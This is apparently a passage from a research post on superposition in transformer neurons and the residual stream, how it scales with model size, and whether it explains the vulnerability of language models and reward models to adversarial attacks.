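*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for a password-cracking tool and for a Gospel, which seem unrelated. In both cases, it pushed the model towards the token "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. An MLP neuron always writes along the same line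 in activation space, so if two unrelated concepts shared that line, the neuron would tend to write both whenever it was active. The low rate is good evidence that unrelated concepts rarely share a neuron's output.

### Clean neurons, crowded directions

These findings are about polysemantic neurons, but superposition can exist without such neurons. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to the same activation vector, the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, so about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If each neuron represents a different feature and later layers can distinguish the neurons' outputs, many of the output directions must overlap. Monosemantic neurons would then be evidence for superposition in the residual stream.

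Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which supports counting the layers together. But many neurons may do nearly the same thing, so the number of distinct features could be much lower than 459,000.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) similarly expects a typical transformer to compress features into nearly orthogonal directions in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors reasons that the residual stream needs compression much more and that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. The toy autoencoder's hidden layer has no ReLU, so it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP, and Stevinson and colleagues designed their bottleneck to imitate a residual stream. Findings about MLP neurons are therefore only indirect evidence about the toy models.

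An attack could exploit interference even if every neuron had only one meaning. An MLP neuron's activation depends on the inner product between its input weights and the residual stream. Small changes to many features that overlap with those weights could therefore activate the "John" neuron when the text has nothing to do with anyone called John. Researchers could test this by checking whether the neurons that an attack wrongly activates are the ones whose input weights overlap most with the features it changed.

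Gorton and Lewis's explanation of why robust networks are easier to interpret is weaker if most neurons in ordinary networks already respond mainly to one feature, because adversarial training then has few polysemantic neurons to remove. Cammarata's image classifiers would allow a direct test. If the improved version of InceptionV1 is as easy to attack as the original, polysemantic neurons did not make the original vulnerable.

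In the finding most relevant to memorization, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In the toy autoencoder, a stored example can have almost any position on the polygon, so its neighbours need not be related to it. The finding is therefore more consistent with recall through general features than with a separate direction for each item.

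But a fact usually occurs in many different texts, unlike a passage that a model has memorized word for word. A direction used for only one passage would also rarely be active in the text researchers use to study neurons, so they could easily miss it.

### What happens as models grow

Superposition can rise or fall with model size, depending on how the number of features grows and on the measure of superposition. The table shows three cases with evenly spread unit vectors.

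| Dimensions (m) | Features (n) | Average squared overlap | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.00098 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 50,000 | 0.00048 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.00049 | 50 |

Doubling the width m halves the average squared overlap whether or not the number of features also doubles. But the strength of attacks on the toy autoencoder depends on the number of features per dimension, not on this average, so the 1/m trend that Liu and colleagues measured does not imply that larger models are harder to attack.

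A wider model can have the same vocabulary as a narrower one, but it probably has more features of other kinds. In Cammarata's larger image classifiers, neurons for specific kinds of car replaced the single car neuron. Nobody knows whether, in general, the number of features grows faster or slower than width.

The number of features active at once also matters, because each adds interference. According to inneratom-ai, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Part of this increase comes from depth, since the largest model has 62 layers and the smallest has 18. The number needed per layer rises about sixfold, while the width rises about eightfold, from 640 to 5,376, so by this rough measure the larger model is not more crowded.

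If each memorized text has its own direction, these directions may become more crowded as models grow. Liu and colleagues estimate that the parameter count of the Chinchilla language models grows as m^2.52, where m is the width, so doubling the width multiplies the number of parameters by 5.7. If storage capacity grows in proportion, a model with twice the width that fills its capacity stores about twice as many texts per dimension in each layer, even with the texts spread over its additional layers.

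Robustness does not follow a simple trend with size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, to classify text. Their main attack appended ten tokens, chosen using gradients, to a text. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size seemed to make no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

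Larger models did need fewer attacked examples for adversarial training to make them robust, but the training took more compute. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found no steady benefit from size when it attacked three reward models, which score the answers of other models. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally more robust than the 1-billion and 8-billion ones.

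Neither study measured superposition, and both used attacks that change or add whole words or tokens, so the toy formulas for small changes apply only loosely. But Howe and colleagues started from the same pretrained models for every task, so a model of a given size presumably had about the same amount of superposition each time. Since size helped on some tasks and not on others, the total amount of superposition cannot by itself determine vulnerability, though the overlaps relevant to each task might.

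Suppose researchers found that the larger of these models were less vulnerable to adversarial attacks but had the same number of features per dimension. The total amount of superposition could not explain the difference, but a less harmful arrangement of features could. To test that explanation, researchers would have to identify which overlaps between features are harmful before running the attacks.

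If superposition fell and vulnerability did not, superposition would probably not be the main cause, but it could still be one of several. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change. Suppose an attacker can fool a network with a change of length 0.1 to a non-robust feature or a change of length 0.2 that exploits interference. Removing the interference would not make the network measurably more robust, because the smaller change would still work. Researchers would first have to remove the non-robust feature and then check whether reducing the interference raises the length of the smallest successful change above 0.2.
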